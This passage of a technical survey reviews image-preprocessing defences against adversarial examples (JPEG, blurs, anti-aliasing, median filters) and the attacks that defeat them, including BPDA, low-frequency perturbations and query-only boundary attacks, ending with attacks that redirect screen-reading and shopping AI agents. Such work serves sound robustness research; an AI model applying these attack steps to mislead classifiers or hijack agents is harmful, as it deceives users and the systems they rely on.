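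The main limitation is the small budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget on CIFAR-10. The new layer did better than an adversarially trained ResNet-20, which kept 36.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but that was an easy comparison because Lukasik and colleagues had trained the ResNet-20 with one-step FGSM at 8/255. The larger ResNet-50 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba trained with PGD kept 74.7% accuracy under PGD at 2/255.

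On ImageNet, the layer gave no useful robustness by itself. Combined with one-step adversarial training at 4/255, it reached 53.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary first layer trained the same way. The comparison network's adversarial training appears to have failed, given how low 1.1% is, so the gap is weak evidence of the layer's benefit.

The attacks had full access to the network, including its first layer, and AutoAttack contains one method that needs no gradient. But the main paper reports no attack designed for this layer and no check for gradient masking. In three rows of the table, the one-step FGSM caused slightly more errors in the new network than 40 steps of PGD, which is a common sign of masking. AutoAttack caused errors that neither FGSM nor PGD had caused.

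### Anti-aliased layers

Networks usually shrink their internal maps from layer to layer by keeping only some of the values. If a map contains detail too fine for the smaller grid, that detail reappears as a false coarse pattern. This effect is called aliasing, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba proposed that adversarial perturbations exploit it.

They illustrate this with a layer that subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it and keeps every second result. Suppose an attacker adds +1, −1, +1, −1 to a flat row of pixels. The differences are +2, −2, +2, −2, and the layer keeps only +2, +2. The layer has turned the finest possible wave, which people can hardly see, into a uniform shift. The attacker can draw any coarse picture in the layer's output by reversing the signs in chosen places.

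The standard remedy is to blur the map before shrinking it. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) reports that such blurs improved accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images. It also notes that a network's large early kernels could learn this blur, while the 1 × 1 kernels in its shortcut connections cannot, because each covers only one position.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba blurred before every reduction in size and also treated two other sources of aliasing, max-pooling and the ReLU. The ReLU creates new high frequencies when it cuts off the negative half of a wave, so they enlarged each feature map before the ReLU, then blurred and shrank it afterwards. They also shifted the values upwards where necessary so that at least 60% pass through the ReLU. On a ResNet-50, the blurs worked much better with this shift than without it.

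The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. In the last row, only the first two of the network's five blocks have anti-aliasing.

| Network | CIFAR-10, unaltered | 2/255 | 8/255 | TinyImageNet, unaltered | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Anti-aliased | 87.4% | 61.7% | 5.7% | 48.5% | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.6% | 74.7% | 42.1% | 55.6% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
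| Adversarially trained and anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 39.5% | 57.0% | 45.6% | 15.5% |

Without adversarial training, anti-aliasing helped far more against perturbations of 2/255 than blurring the image before it entered the network, which gave 29.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Blurring the image can't remove the high frequencies that later layers create. But the gain from anti-aliasing had almost disappeared at 8/255, and on TinyImageNet the anti-aliased network lost 18 points of clean accuracy.

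Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that gradient masking can't explain their results, because the network trains normally through the new layers. That makes masking less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that 20 steps of PGD find the best perturbation, and they did not run AutoAttack. A gain under PGD may not hold under AutoAttack. In Suresh and colleagues' comparison table, another anti-aliasing method, FrequencyLowCut pooling, raised a ResNet-20's accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 27.0% to 30.3% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 12.4% to 8.5%.

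Adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training made little difference at 2/255 and lowered accuracy by about three points at 8/255. It helped against ℓ2 attacks, which the training had not included. At the strongest ℓ2 setting, accuracy under PGD rose from 22.3% to 38.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.3% to 47.1% on TinyImageNet.

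## Tests against attackers who ignore the preprocessing

Many tests of preprocessing use perturbations made without accounting for it. The attacker may have the network's weights but ignore the filter, or may have attacked a different network. Filters often undo such perturbations, though they usually also reduce accuracy on clean images. They can therefore protect against old attack images, attacks transferred from other models, and attackers who haven't checked how the target prepares its images.

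### JPEG and the size of the perturbation

Dziugaite and colleagues perturbed the ImageNet validation images with FGSM, compressed them at JPEG quality 75 and gave them to OverFeat, a convolutional network with 58% accuracy on unperturbed images. The attack used OverFeat's gradients but did not account for the compression.

| Perturbation | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of the loss recovered |
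|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

At a perturbation size of 1/255, JPEG compression raised the probability of "agama" for the lizard described earlier from 0.00006 to 0.96. At 10/255, the average probability of the network's original label was 0.04 both before and after compression.

Dziugaite and colleagues also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would help. They recorded how JPEG changed each value in the attacked image, then shuffled those changes and added them to the attacked image. With a perturbation of 1/255, accuracy fell from 23% to 7%, so JPEG must do something more specific than adding noise.

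They could not say why JPEG reverses small perturbations, but its rounding probably explains much of the effect. If an attacker changes the brightness of every pixel in an 8 × 8 block by 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, the block's 64 cosine coefficients change by about 1 on average. JPEG rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. In the standard table at quality 75, the steps range from 5 to 61, and the largest are mostly at high frequencies. Most high-frequency coefficients in a photograph are near zero, so they still round to zero after a change of 1. A change of 10 often survives at low frequencies, where the steps are smaller.

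### Five transformations, with and without the right weights

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, reported a much more encouraging result. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong "grey-box" attacks and 90% of strong "black-box" attacks on ImageNet. They tested five transformations:

- **Cropping and rescaling:** take 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels, enlarge each to full size and average the network's predictions.
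- **Bit-depth reduction:** store each colour value with 3 bits instead of 8, which leaves 8 possible levels instead of 256.
- **JPEG compression:** compress at quality 75.
- **Total variation minimisation:** pick a random half of the pixels and construct an image that stays close to them but has as little total variation as possible.
- **Image quilting:** rebuild the image from 5 × 5 patches, replacing each with a similar patch from a collection of a million taken from unaltered photographs.

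Guo and colleagues used four attacks: FGSM, a ten-step version of it, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, treating the network as linear at each step. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a wrong answer. They measured each perturbation by dividing its ℓ2 size by that of the image. On their example image, a ten-step attack with a setting of about 8/255 produced a perturbation with a relative size of 0.075.

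With no transformation, FGSM fooled a ResNet-50 on 80% to 90% of images, and the other attacks fooled it on nearly all. Cropping raised accuracy to 40–60%, and total variation minimisation and quilting raised it to 30–40%, compared with 76% on clean images. Training new networks on transformed images helped much more. Quilting then stopped 80% to 90% of each attack on the same attack images, even at relative perturbation sizes close to 0.08. An Inception-v4 network that combined cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting was 75.1% accurate on clean images and at least 70.4% accurate under each attack.

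But those attack images were made using the ordinary ResNet-50, not the retrained networks they were tested on. Guo and colleagues call this setting black-box. In their grey-box setting, the attacker has the retrained network's weights but still ignores the transformation. With perturbations of relative size 0.06, this change lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with quilting from about 65% to between 31% and 40%. Much of the apparent protection had come from the attacker using a different network. JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak defences in the grey-box setting.

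The table shows accuracy in the grey-box setting. The last row is a network trained on FGSM examples made with more than one model.

| Defence | Unaltered | FGSM | Ten-step FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.4% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 44.9% | 41.1% |
| Total variation minimisation | 66.3% | 31.4% | 41.0% | 44.7% | 48.4% |
| Quilting | 69.7% | 39.6% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 30.5% |
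| Adversarial training with FGSM | 80.3% | 69.2% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 22.2% |

Guo and colleagues point out that the comparison with adversarial training is uneven. The attacker didn't know about their transformations, which helped their defences, but the adversarially trained network had been trained on FGSM, one of the attacks.

"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" predicted that median filtering would be a weak defence, because an attacker can compute gradients through it. It predicted that total variation minimisation and quilting would be stronger, because they are random and hard to differentiate. Attackers who took these transformations into account later defeated both.

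### A low-pass filter against five alternatives

Shaham and colleagues ran the most direct test of a low-pass filter. They compared six defences on 1,000 images, using the public Inception-v3 network without retraining it. Two defences use wavelets, short wave-like patterns that each cover only part of the image. Two others use principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation within the image. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered images for Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, which they used to test transferred attacks.

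| Defence | What it does | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Soft-thresholding | Shrinks wavelet coefficients towards zero | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Wavelet approximation | Halves the resolution, then enlarges the image again | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| JPEG | Compresses at quality 23 | 88.3% | 91.2% |
| Low-pass filter | Keeps frequencies within a radius of 65 | 85.5% | 89.0% |
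| Principal components | Keeps the 36 strongest in the whole image | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Principal components of patches | Keeps the 13 strongest among 13 × 13 patches | 73.0% | 81.1% |

JPEG cost less accuracy than the low-pass filter, even though quality 23 has rounding steps roughly four times as coarse as quality 75.

Shaham and colleagues tested transfer attacks by making perturbations against Inception-v3 and trying them on Inception-v4. Perturbations with a relative ℓ2 size below 0.08 did little damage, and none of the defences helped against them. At larger sizes, JPEG was the best defence against FGSM and its iterated version but did poorly against Carlini–Wagner. Soft-thresholding helped against Carlini–Wagner and iterated FGSM. The low-pass filter and both principal-component methods did poorly against all three attacks.

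When the attacker had Inception-v3's weights but ignored the defence, JPEG matched or beat the other defences in most cases. Soft-thresholding and the patch method did better only against large FGSM perturbations. These results may be slightly optimistic, because Shaham and colleagues tuned each defence for this same scenario.

On a 299 × 299 image, the low-pass filter keeps about 15% of the Fourier coefficients, so it would remove about 85% of the energy of noise spread evenly across frequencies. JPEG and soft-thresholding probably did better because they treat each coefficient according to its size, so they can keep a strong edge while removing faint texture at the same frequency. The low-pass filter removes both if they are above its cutoff frequency, and it leaves any part of the perturbation below the cutoff in place.

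JPEG also did best against the two informed attacks described earlier, but this is weak evidence because both took only one FGSM step along an approximate gradient.

### Preprocessing in the 2017 competition

Kurakin and colleagues describe a competition at the 2017 NeurIPS conference that tested defences against other teams' attacks. It received 107 defences and 156 attacks and used 5,000 new images, with the maximum perturbation ranging from 4/255 to 16/255. The attack programs could not access or query the defences, but the attacking teams could practise on public networks, including adversarially trained ones.

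| Place | Preprocessing | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned denoiser | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | 2 × 2 median filter | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 56 | None (best baseline) | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning denoiser was a neural network that predicted the perturbation and subtracted it. Its designers trained it on attacked versions of 20,000 photographs. They required a classifier to respond to the cleaned and original images in nearly the same way, rather than requiring the pixels to match.

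The runner-up enlarged each image to a random size, padded it with zeros to 331 × 331 pixels, and averaged the predictions over 30 random versions. Its classifier was the adversarially trained baseline network in the table, so the randomization raised that network's average accuracy from 77.3% to 92.4% without any retraining.

The averages overstate how well the defences would do against a capable attacker, because weak attacks counted as much as strong ones. The organisers' FGSM attack fooled defences only 35% of the time on average, while the best attack did so 78% of the time. For each of the three preprocessing defences in the table, at least one attack pushed accuracy below 30%, even though the attack's designers had not seen the defence.

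Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who submitted the median filter, measured its effect separately, using Carlini–Wagner perturbations of up to 16/255. The table shows the share of images misclassified.

| Classifier | Source of the perturbations | No filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception-v3 | The same network | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary Inception-v4 | Seven other ordinary networks | 80.6% | 75.6% |
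| Four adversarially trained networks | Seven ordinary networks | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| Four adversarially trained networks | The same four networks | 100% | 39.4% |

The filter barely helped ordinary networks. It may have made the adversarially trained group slightly worse against transferred attacks, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 160 images, so a difference of 5 or 6 points is not reliable. The filter greatly helped this group when the attacker had the networks' weights and ignored the filter. At a budget of 2/255, it cut the group's error rate from 91.9% to 10.6%.

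One possible reason is gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues say adversarial training often caused it at the time. A perturbation found by following a misleading gradient may work only on the exact image the attacker designed, so slight smoothing could undo it. During the competition, teams developed smoothed perturbations that fooled such filters 50% to 60% of the time.

### Blurring and a retina-inspired filter

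Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, tested averaging filters against FGSM and three other attacks, all designed with full access to the network but without accounting for the filter. Filtering raised top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses, from about 10% to as much as 89%. Wider filters lowered it by removing important features. Khalid and colleagues saw the result mainly as a lesson for attackers, because someone who tampers with a camera alters the image before preprocessing and so needs changes that survive it.

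In *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness*, Ziyadinov and Tereshonok (2023) also got large gains from a Gaussian blur. They blurred part of the training set by random amounts so that the network could cope with blurred images, then added FGSM perturbations to the test images and blurred the results. Filtering took less than 0.4% of the total recognition time. The table gives the accuracy of EfficientNet-B3 on ImageNet and on Natural Images, a set with eight classes.

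| Data set | FGSM perturbation | No filter | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 15% of the full range (38/255) | 69.9% | 78.1% |
| ImageNet | 20% (51/255) | 48.1% | 72.0% |
| Natural Images | 10% (about 26/255) | 81.4% | 99.6% |
| Natural Images | 20% (51/255) | 25.0% | 88.1% |

The attack seems to have been weak. Without the filter, the ImageNet network still classified 70% of images correctly under a perturbation almost ten times the usual budget of 4/255. Ziyadinov and Tereshonok chose the filter's width based on accuracy under these same attacks. They did not test PGD, though they expected the filter to work against it. They warned that the filter may fail against low-frequency perturbations.

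Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate smoothing filter, the "G-filter", in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*. It simulates a grid of light-sensitive cells, one per pixel, joined by electrical connections. Each cell's voltage moves towards those of its neighbours, which smooths the image. After 300 simulated milliseconds, the filter outputs each cell's peak voltage.

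Yue and colleagues trained three networks on filtered greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The networks kept 56% to 71% accuracy under FGSM at about 4/255 and 44% to 68% under 30 steps of PGD at about 8/255. Networks trained with JPEG or bit-depth reduction kept about 20% under FGSM and 10% under PGD. When the training images also included random black and white specks, two of the three filtered networks kept more than 80% under PGD.

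The test favoured the filter because the attack computed its gradients on unfiltered images, which the networks never received in training or in use. Two of the results suggest that this made the gradients unreliable. The ResNet-50 trained with specks was 83.1% accurate under PGD but 75.7% accurate under FGSM, and Inception-v3 showed the same pattern. PGD should have done more damage, because it took 30 steps and had twice the perturbation budget. When Yue and colleagues passed the gradient through the filter, both attacks succeeded and the gain in robustness disappeared. They suggest that the filter had been masking the true gradient.

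### Attacks on models that read screens

Preprocessing also stops many attacks on newer kinds of models when the attacks aren't adapted to it. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that take a screenshot and an instruction and return the position to click. In one example, a perturbation moved the click from a quantity field to the checkout button.

The attacker had full access to the model and ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255. Ran and Zhao then applied either JPEG compression or a Gaussian blur, which the attacker had not accounted for. The table gives success rates on tasks the model had performed correctly with the unaltered screenshot.

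| Attacker's goal | No preprocessing | JPEG or blur |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong click | 73–75% | 13–21% |
| A click on a chosen element | 45–63% | 2–5% |

JPEG and blur also lowered accuracy on unaltered screenshots by up to 5 percentage points, so some of the remaining wrong clicks may come from the preprocessing.

Transferring the perturbations between the two models weakened the attack by a similar amount in most cases. Perturbations made for OS-Atlas caused a wrong click in UGround 17% of the time, and those made for UGround caused one in OS-Atlas 39% of the time. They caused a click on the attacker's chosen element only 3% and 9% of the time, respectively. An attacker who doesn't know how the target prepares its screenshots seems to be about as disadvantaged as one who doesn't have the right model. Ran and Zhao did not test an attack that accounted for the preprocessing.

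### Why a stronger attack can be easier to filter out

In 2016, JPEG recovered little of the accuracy lost to one-step FGSM at 10/255. However, JPEG and blur stopped most of the 100-step attacks at 16/255 on the screen-reading models. The models and tasks are very different, but the type of attack may also matter. Dziugaite and colleagues note earlier evidence that FGSM perturbations survive many image transformations, including JPEG. The runner-up team in the 2017 competition suggested that iterated attacks fit their perturbations too closely to one network, so small changes to the image destroy them.

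An attack can also be fragile because it looks for the smallest change that works. Kurakin and colleagues mention an early attack of this kind that could sometimes be defeated just by rounding the pixels to 8 bits. The Carlini–Wagner attack has an adjustable margin, $\kappa$, which sets how far the wrong class's score must exceed the right one's:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x-x'\|_2^2 + \lambda \max\big(-\kappa,\ Z(x')_{y} - \max_{c\neq y} Z(x')_c\big)$$

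Here $Z(x')_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, $y$ is its original prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between perturbation size and attack success. With $\kappa = 0$, moving past the decision boundary doesn't improve the attack's objective, so a filter that shifts the scores slightly can restore the correct prediction. Guo and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues both used $\kappa = 0$ and then enlarged the finished perturbations by a constant factor. A larger $\kappa$ would have made the attack optimize for more confident errors, which should survive filtering more often even if the attacker knows nothing about the filter.

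## Tests against attackers who adapt to the preprocessing

An attacker who knows about a filter can usually defeat it with a small change to a standard attack. An attacker who doesn't know which filter is in use can, for example, confine the perturbation to low frequencies or design it to survive many different filters.

### Attacking through the preprocessing

Let $g$ be the preprocessing and $L(z)$ the network's loss on the image $z$ that it receives. The attacker wants to raise $L(g(x))$. By the chain rule, the gradient is

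$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) = J_g(x)^T\, v, \qquad v = \nabla_z L(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Each entry of the matrix $J_g(x)$ is the rate at which one output value of the preprocessing changes with one input value. For a linear blur, $J_g(x)$ is the matrix $H$ from the earlier derivation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker can often defeat a smooth preprocessing defence just by following the gradient computed through it.

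JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction both round, so their slopes are zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. In its simplest form, the attacker runs the real preprocessing forwards but treats it as the identity, an operation that changes nothing, when computing the gradient. This replaces $J_g$ with the identity matrix:

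$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z L(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Against JPEG, each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Compress the current attacked image.
2. Run the network on the compressed image and compute the gradient with respect to its pixels.
3. Move the uncompressed image a small step in the direction of that gradient, and clip the total change to the budget.
4. Start again with the new image.

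This works because the preprocessing is supposed to leave the picture looking much the same. If $g(x)$ always stays close to $x$, then when $x$ rises by a reasonable amount, $g(x)$ has to rise by about as much, even if it does so in jumps. For example, the eight levels of 3-bit colour are about 36 apart on the 0 to 255 scale. Suppose an image's values are spread evenly between these levels and an attacker raises all of them by 8. About 22% of the values cross a rounding threshold and jump by 36, and the rest don't change after rounding. The average rise is 8, the same as without rounding.

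An attacker can raise the loss with a gradient direction that is only roughly right. A small step along $v$ changes the loss in proportion to $\langle J_g^T v,\, v\rangle$, so the loss rises whenever this inner product is positive. For the blur [1, 2, 1]/4, the inner product is the sum over all frequencies of the energy of $v$ times the blur's gain. The gain is never negative, so even an attacker who treated this blur as the identity would make progress, though less efficiently than with the exact gradient.

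The forward pass has to use the real preprocessing, because otherwise the attacker fools the network on images that the defence never produces. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, their attacks became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step follows a slightly wrong gradient. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. When Shaham and colleagues evaluated the gradient at the filtered image, they were in effect using the identity form of BPDA, but with only one step.

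If the output of the preprocessing doesn't resemble the input, the attacker needs a better approximation than the identity function to compute the gradient. "Thermometer encoding" replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit switches abruptly from zero to one as the colour value rises past a threshold. Athalye and colleagues kept these switches in the forward pass but replaced each one with a gradual ramp when computing the gradient. For preprocessing that makes random choices, they averaged the gradient over many draws.

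### The review of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their method withstood attackers with full access, but none had a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits set in the original papers. The other two used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness of either below the level its paper claimed.

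Five of the seven defences processed the image before classifying it. One of these, by Guo, Rana and colleagues, used transformations that included cropping, JPEG compression and image quilting. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the original result on an Inception-v3 network, where the strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60% against an attacker who did not account for them. They then used knowledge of the transformations to attack 1,000 ImageNet images, with the smallest perturbation size in the original paper. Accuracy with the strongest transformation fell to 0%, and the network assigned every image to a wrong class that the attackers had picked at random.

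Attacking JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction required only the identity approximation. Cropping required averaging over random crops, and total variation minimisation and quilting required both techniques. Because BPDA doesn't need a transformation's derivatives, total variation minimisation and quilting were easier to attack than Guo, Rana and colleagues had expected.

An accuracy of 0% at one perturbation budget doesn't rule out a small benefit, because the attacker may still have needed a larger perturbation than without the filter. Carlini and Wagner measured the perturbation size directly for a 3 × 3 average and found no such benefit.

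Preprocessing can make a robust network less robust. Thermometer encoding alone had appeared to give 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 1% with perturbations about half that size. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had appeared to give 80%, and they reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. They attribute the loss to the training, which used a weaker attack designed for the encoding, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

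### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is hiding the gradient:

- **One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.** PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then improve on it, so it should never do worse.
- **Attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with full access.** An attacker with full access can ignore the extra information.
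- **Attacks with an unlimited budget don't always succeed.** With no limit, an attacker can replace the picture altogether.
- **Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.** Trying 100,000 random perturbations should not beat a search that has a useful direction to follow.
- **A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.** Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one.

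They caution that these signs may not identify every case. The first sign appeared in some of the results for the retina-inspired filter and the max-pooling layer discussed earlier. The second appeared in the paper that proposed thermometer encoding, where perturbations transferred from another adversarially trained network cut accuracy to 67%, while the paper's own attack with full access left it at 80%.

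Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, describes SABRE, a defence that filters the image's spectrum and reconstructs the image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers published it at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, and reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, succeeded only 11% of the time.

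The paper also reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any picture solid grey. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.6% without an attack and 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD. A hundred steps of PGD did less damage than one step of FGSM.

The cause was a misuse of BPDA. SABRE was smooth, so its exact gradient was available, but the evaluation code replaced that gradient with the identity. Carlini changed one line to remove the replacement, and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then changed the defence three times, and Carlini broke each new version. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

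| Version of SABRE | Problem with the gradient | Carlini's change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The identity replaced a useful gradient | Use the real gradient | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a slope with the wrong sign | Treat the rounding as the identity | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Leave out the rounding while attacking | 0% |
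| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network himself because the designers had not supplied one.

The second version kept some robustness on MNIST, where it rounded every pixel to pure black or white. Carlini's attack succeeded on only 21% of the digits. Rounding alone did better, with a success rate of 13% reported in earlier work. Rounding works here because most pixels in these digits are already close to black or white. The usual MNIST budget is 0.3, so an attacker can raise a pixel from 0.05 to 0.35, but that is still below the threshold of 0.5 and rounding removes the change. This nonlinear filter therefore removes departures from natural images while barely altering the images themselves. However, it depends on coarse rounding. When Carlini rounded to the nearest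 tenth instead, the attack succeeded on every digit. Photographs contain many intermediate values, so rounding them to two levels would destroy much of the picture.

### Attacks confined to low frequencies

An attacker can also design a perturbation without knowing which filter is in use. Any filter that leaves the image recognisable has to let low frequencies through, so a perturbation made only of low frequencies will mostly survive.

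Sharma and colleagues built this restriction into the attack. They take the cosine transform of the perturbation $\delta$, multiply it by a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, and transform it back:

$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(m \odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big)$$

The attack then follows the gradient of the loss at $x + \mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta)$ with respect to $\delta$. It therefore searches for the best perturbation within the allowed frequencies at every step, which works better than finding an unrestricted perturbation and filtering it afterwards. For 299 × 299 images, the mask kept the lowest $n \times n$ frequency components, with $n$ from 32 to 256.

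The blur [1, 2, 1]/4 weakens a wave at the top of the 32-component band by only about 3% in each direction, and one at the top of the 128-component band by 39%. JPEG also lets slow changes through. At quality 75 with the standard table, it rounds the average brightness of each 8 × 8 block to about the nearest 1/255, so a smooth shift of 2/255 across the block remains.

Sharma and colleagues tested the preprocessors of the four best defences in the 2017 competition: the learned denoiser, random resizing and padding, the median filter, and a mixture of shifts, zooms and rotations. They put each in front of the same adversarially trained network and computed the perturbations against that network alone, without using any knowledge of the preprocessing. The low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones, and the preprocessors added almost nothing to the network's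 own robustness. The winning denoiser did not change the success rate, even when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong class.

The low-frequency attack's advantage could have come from searching fewer dimensions. To test this, Sharma and colleagues ran attacks limited to the same number of components, taken from the high frequencies, the middle frequencies or a random selection. The low-frequency attack beat all three. Smoothing the perturbation with a Gaussian filter, or shrinking and then enlarging it, gave much the same results as the low-frequency mask.

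Restricting the attack to low frequencies gave no advantage against ordinary networks. It did worse than the unrestricted attack when the attacker had full access to the network, and low-frequency perturbations transferred no better between ordinary networks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the defences had reduced vulnerability only outside the low frequencies, which would explain why low-frequency attacks fooled defended networks about as easily as undefended ones. The network in these tests dates from 2017, when adversarial training often masked gradients, so the comparison may not hold for the best networks today. The finding about the preprocessors doesn't depend on this, because it comes from comparing the same network with and without them.

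### Can people see low-frequency perturbations?

Sharma and colleagues concede that their perturbations were visible. At the competition's limit of 16/255, restricting the attack to 128 × 128 components or fewer left noticeable patterns, though a standing woman was still recognisable as one. They suggest that a network relying on low frequencies might resist all *imperceptible* perturbations without adversarial training. This is probably the reading of their results most favourable to filtering, since a filter would then force attackers to make visible changes.

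An attacker doesn't have to use the whole perturbation budget. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) tests the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, on an ordinary ResNet-50. It compares attacks that can change all 150,528 values of an image with attacks limited to the lowest-frequency cosine components.

| Adjustable numbers | Success rate | Typical change per value |
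|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 1.3/255 |
| 2,352 (lowest 28 × 28 per colour) | 100% | 2.1/255 |
| 588 (lowest 14 × 14) | 95.5% | 3.2/255 |
| 147 (lowest 7 × 7) | 56.0% | 3.2/255 |

With one sixty-fourth of the dimensions, the attack still fooled the network on every image, and the perturbation was only about 1.6 times as large. Guo, Frank and Weinberger describe the perturbations as imperceptible. The finest waves in the second row have about 14 cycles per image, so even a low-pass filter much stronger than the one Shaham and colleagues used would leave these perturbations almost unchanged. However, the attack targeted an ordinary network, and a network behind such a filter would not necessarily misclassify the same images, because the filter also changes the rest of the picture.

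Low-frequency attacks had no advantage on CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained network at 8/255, Sharma and colleagues' unrestricted attack succeeded 54.6% of the time. Its success rate fell to 46.4% when restricted to the lowest 16 × 16 components, and to 37.0% with the lowest 8 × 8. They explain that 32 × 32 pixel images are too small to have a rich range of frequencies. The attack still kept most of its success with a quarter of the components, so a low-pass filter would not have removed the threat.

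### Attacks that use only the predicted label

Some attackers have neither the weights nor a similar network, but can submit images to the target classifier and read its answers. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the boundary attack for this case. The attacker starts from an image that the classifier mislabels, such as random noise, and gradually moves it towards the original photograph. At each step, the attacker adds a little random noise, moves the image slightly closer to the photograph and submits the result. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise tries different noise.

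Guo, Frank and Weinberger changed only the noise, drawing it from low frequencies. Random low-frequency changes fool a network more often than random changes to individual pixels, so the attacker wastes fewer queries. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the median number of queries needed to bring the typical change below about 8/255 fell from 4,020 to 1,128. Low-frequency noise also cut the median from 22,389 queries to 12,444 in a different attack, which estimates the gradient from the target's scores and aims for a chosen class.

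They also put JPEG compression at quality 75, or bit-depth reduction to 3 bits, in front of the network. The ordinary boundary attack then made no progress, probably because rounding erased many of its small, fine-grained changes and so the network's answers gave the attacker little information. The low-frequency version still worked without knowledge of the transformation, and after 30,000 queries it had reduced its typical change to about 8/255. The transformations didn't prevent this attack, but it needed many more queries than on the undefended network.

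Guo, Frank and Weinberger attacked a real service, Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of concepts it detects in an image. They counted an attack as successful if the new top concept had not been anywhere in the original list. On a photograph labelled "dog breed", the low-frequency attack changed the top concept to "close-up", and the perturbation was already fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The ordinary boundary attack had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues had fooled the same service earlier, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), but Guo, Frank and Weinberger's attack was the first on it to use only the top concept. They present this as an example and give no success rate, so it shows that the attack could work on a deployed system in 2018 but not how often.

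### JPEG and noise in front of web agents

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) confirms the same weakness in a newer use of image models, an AI agent that shops. The agent was built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that reads images and text. It saw a shop page with photographs of five products and had to choose the one it was asked for. The attacker could alter the photograph of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The alteration could be as large as 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The changes were visible, but two people still recognised the products in the altered photographs as accurately as in the originals.

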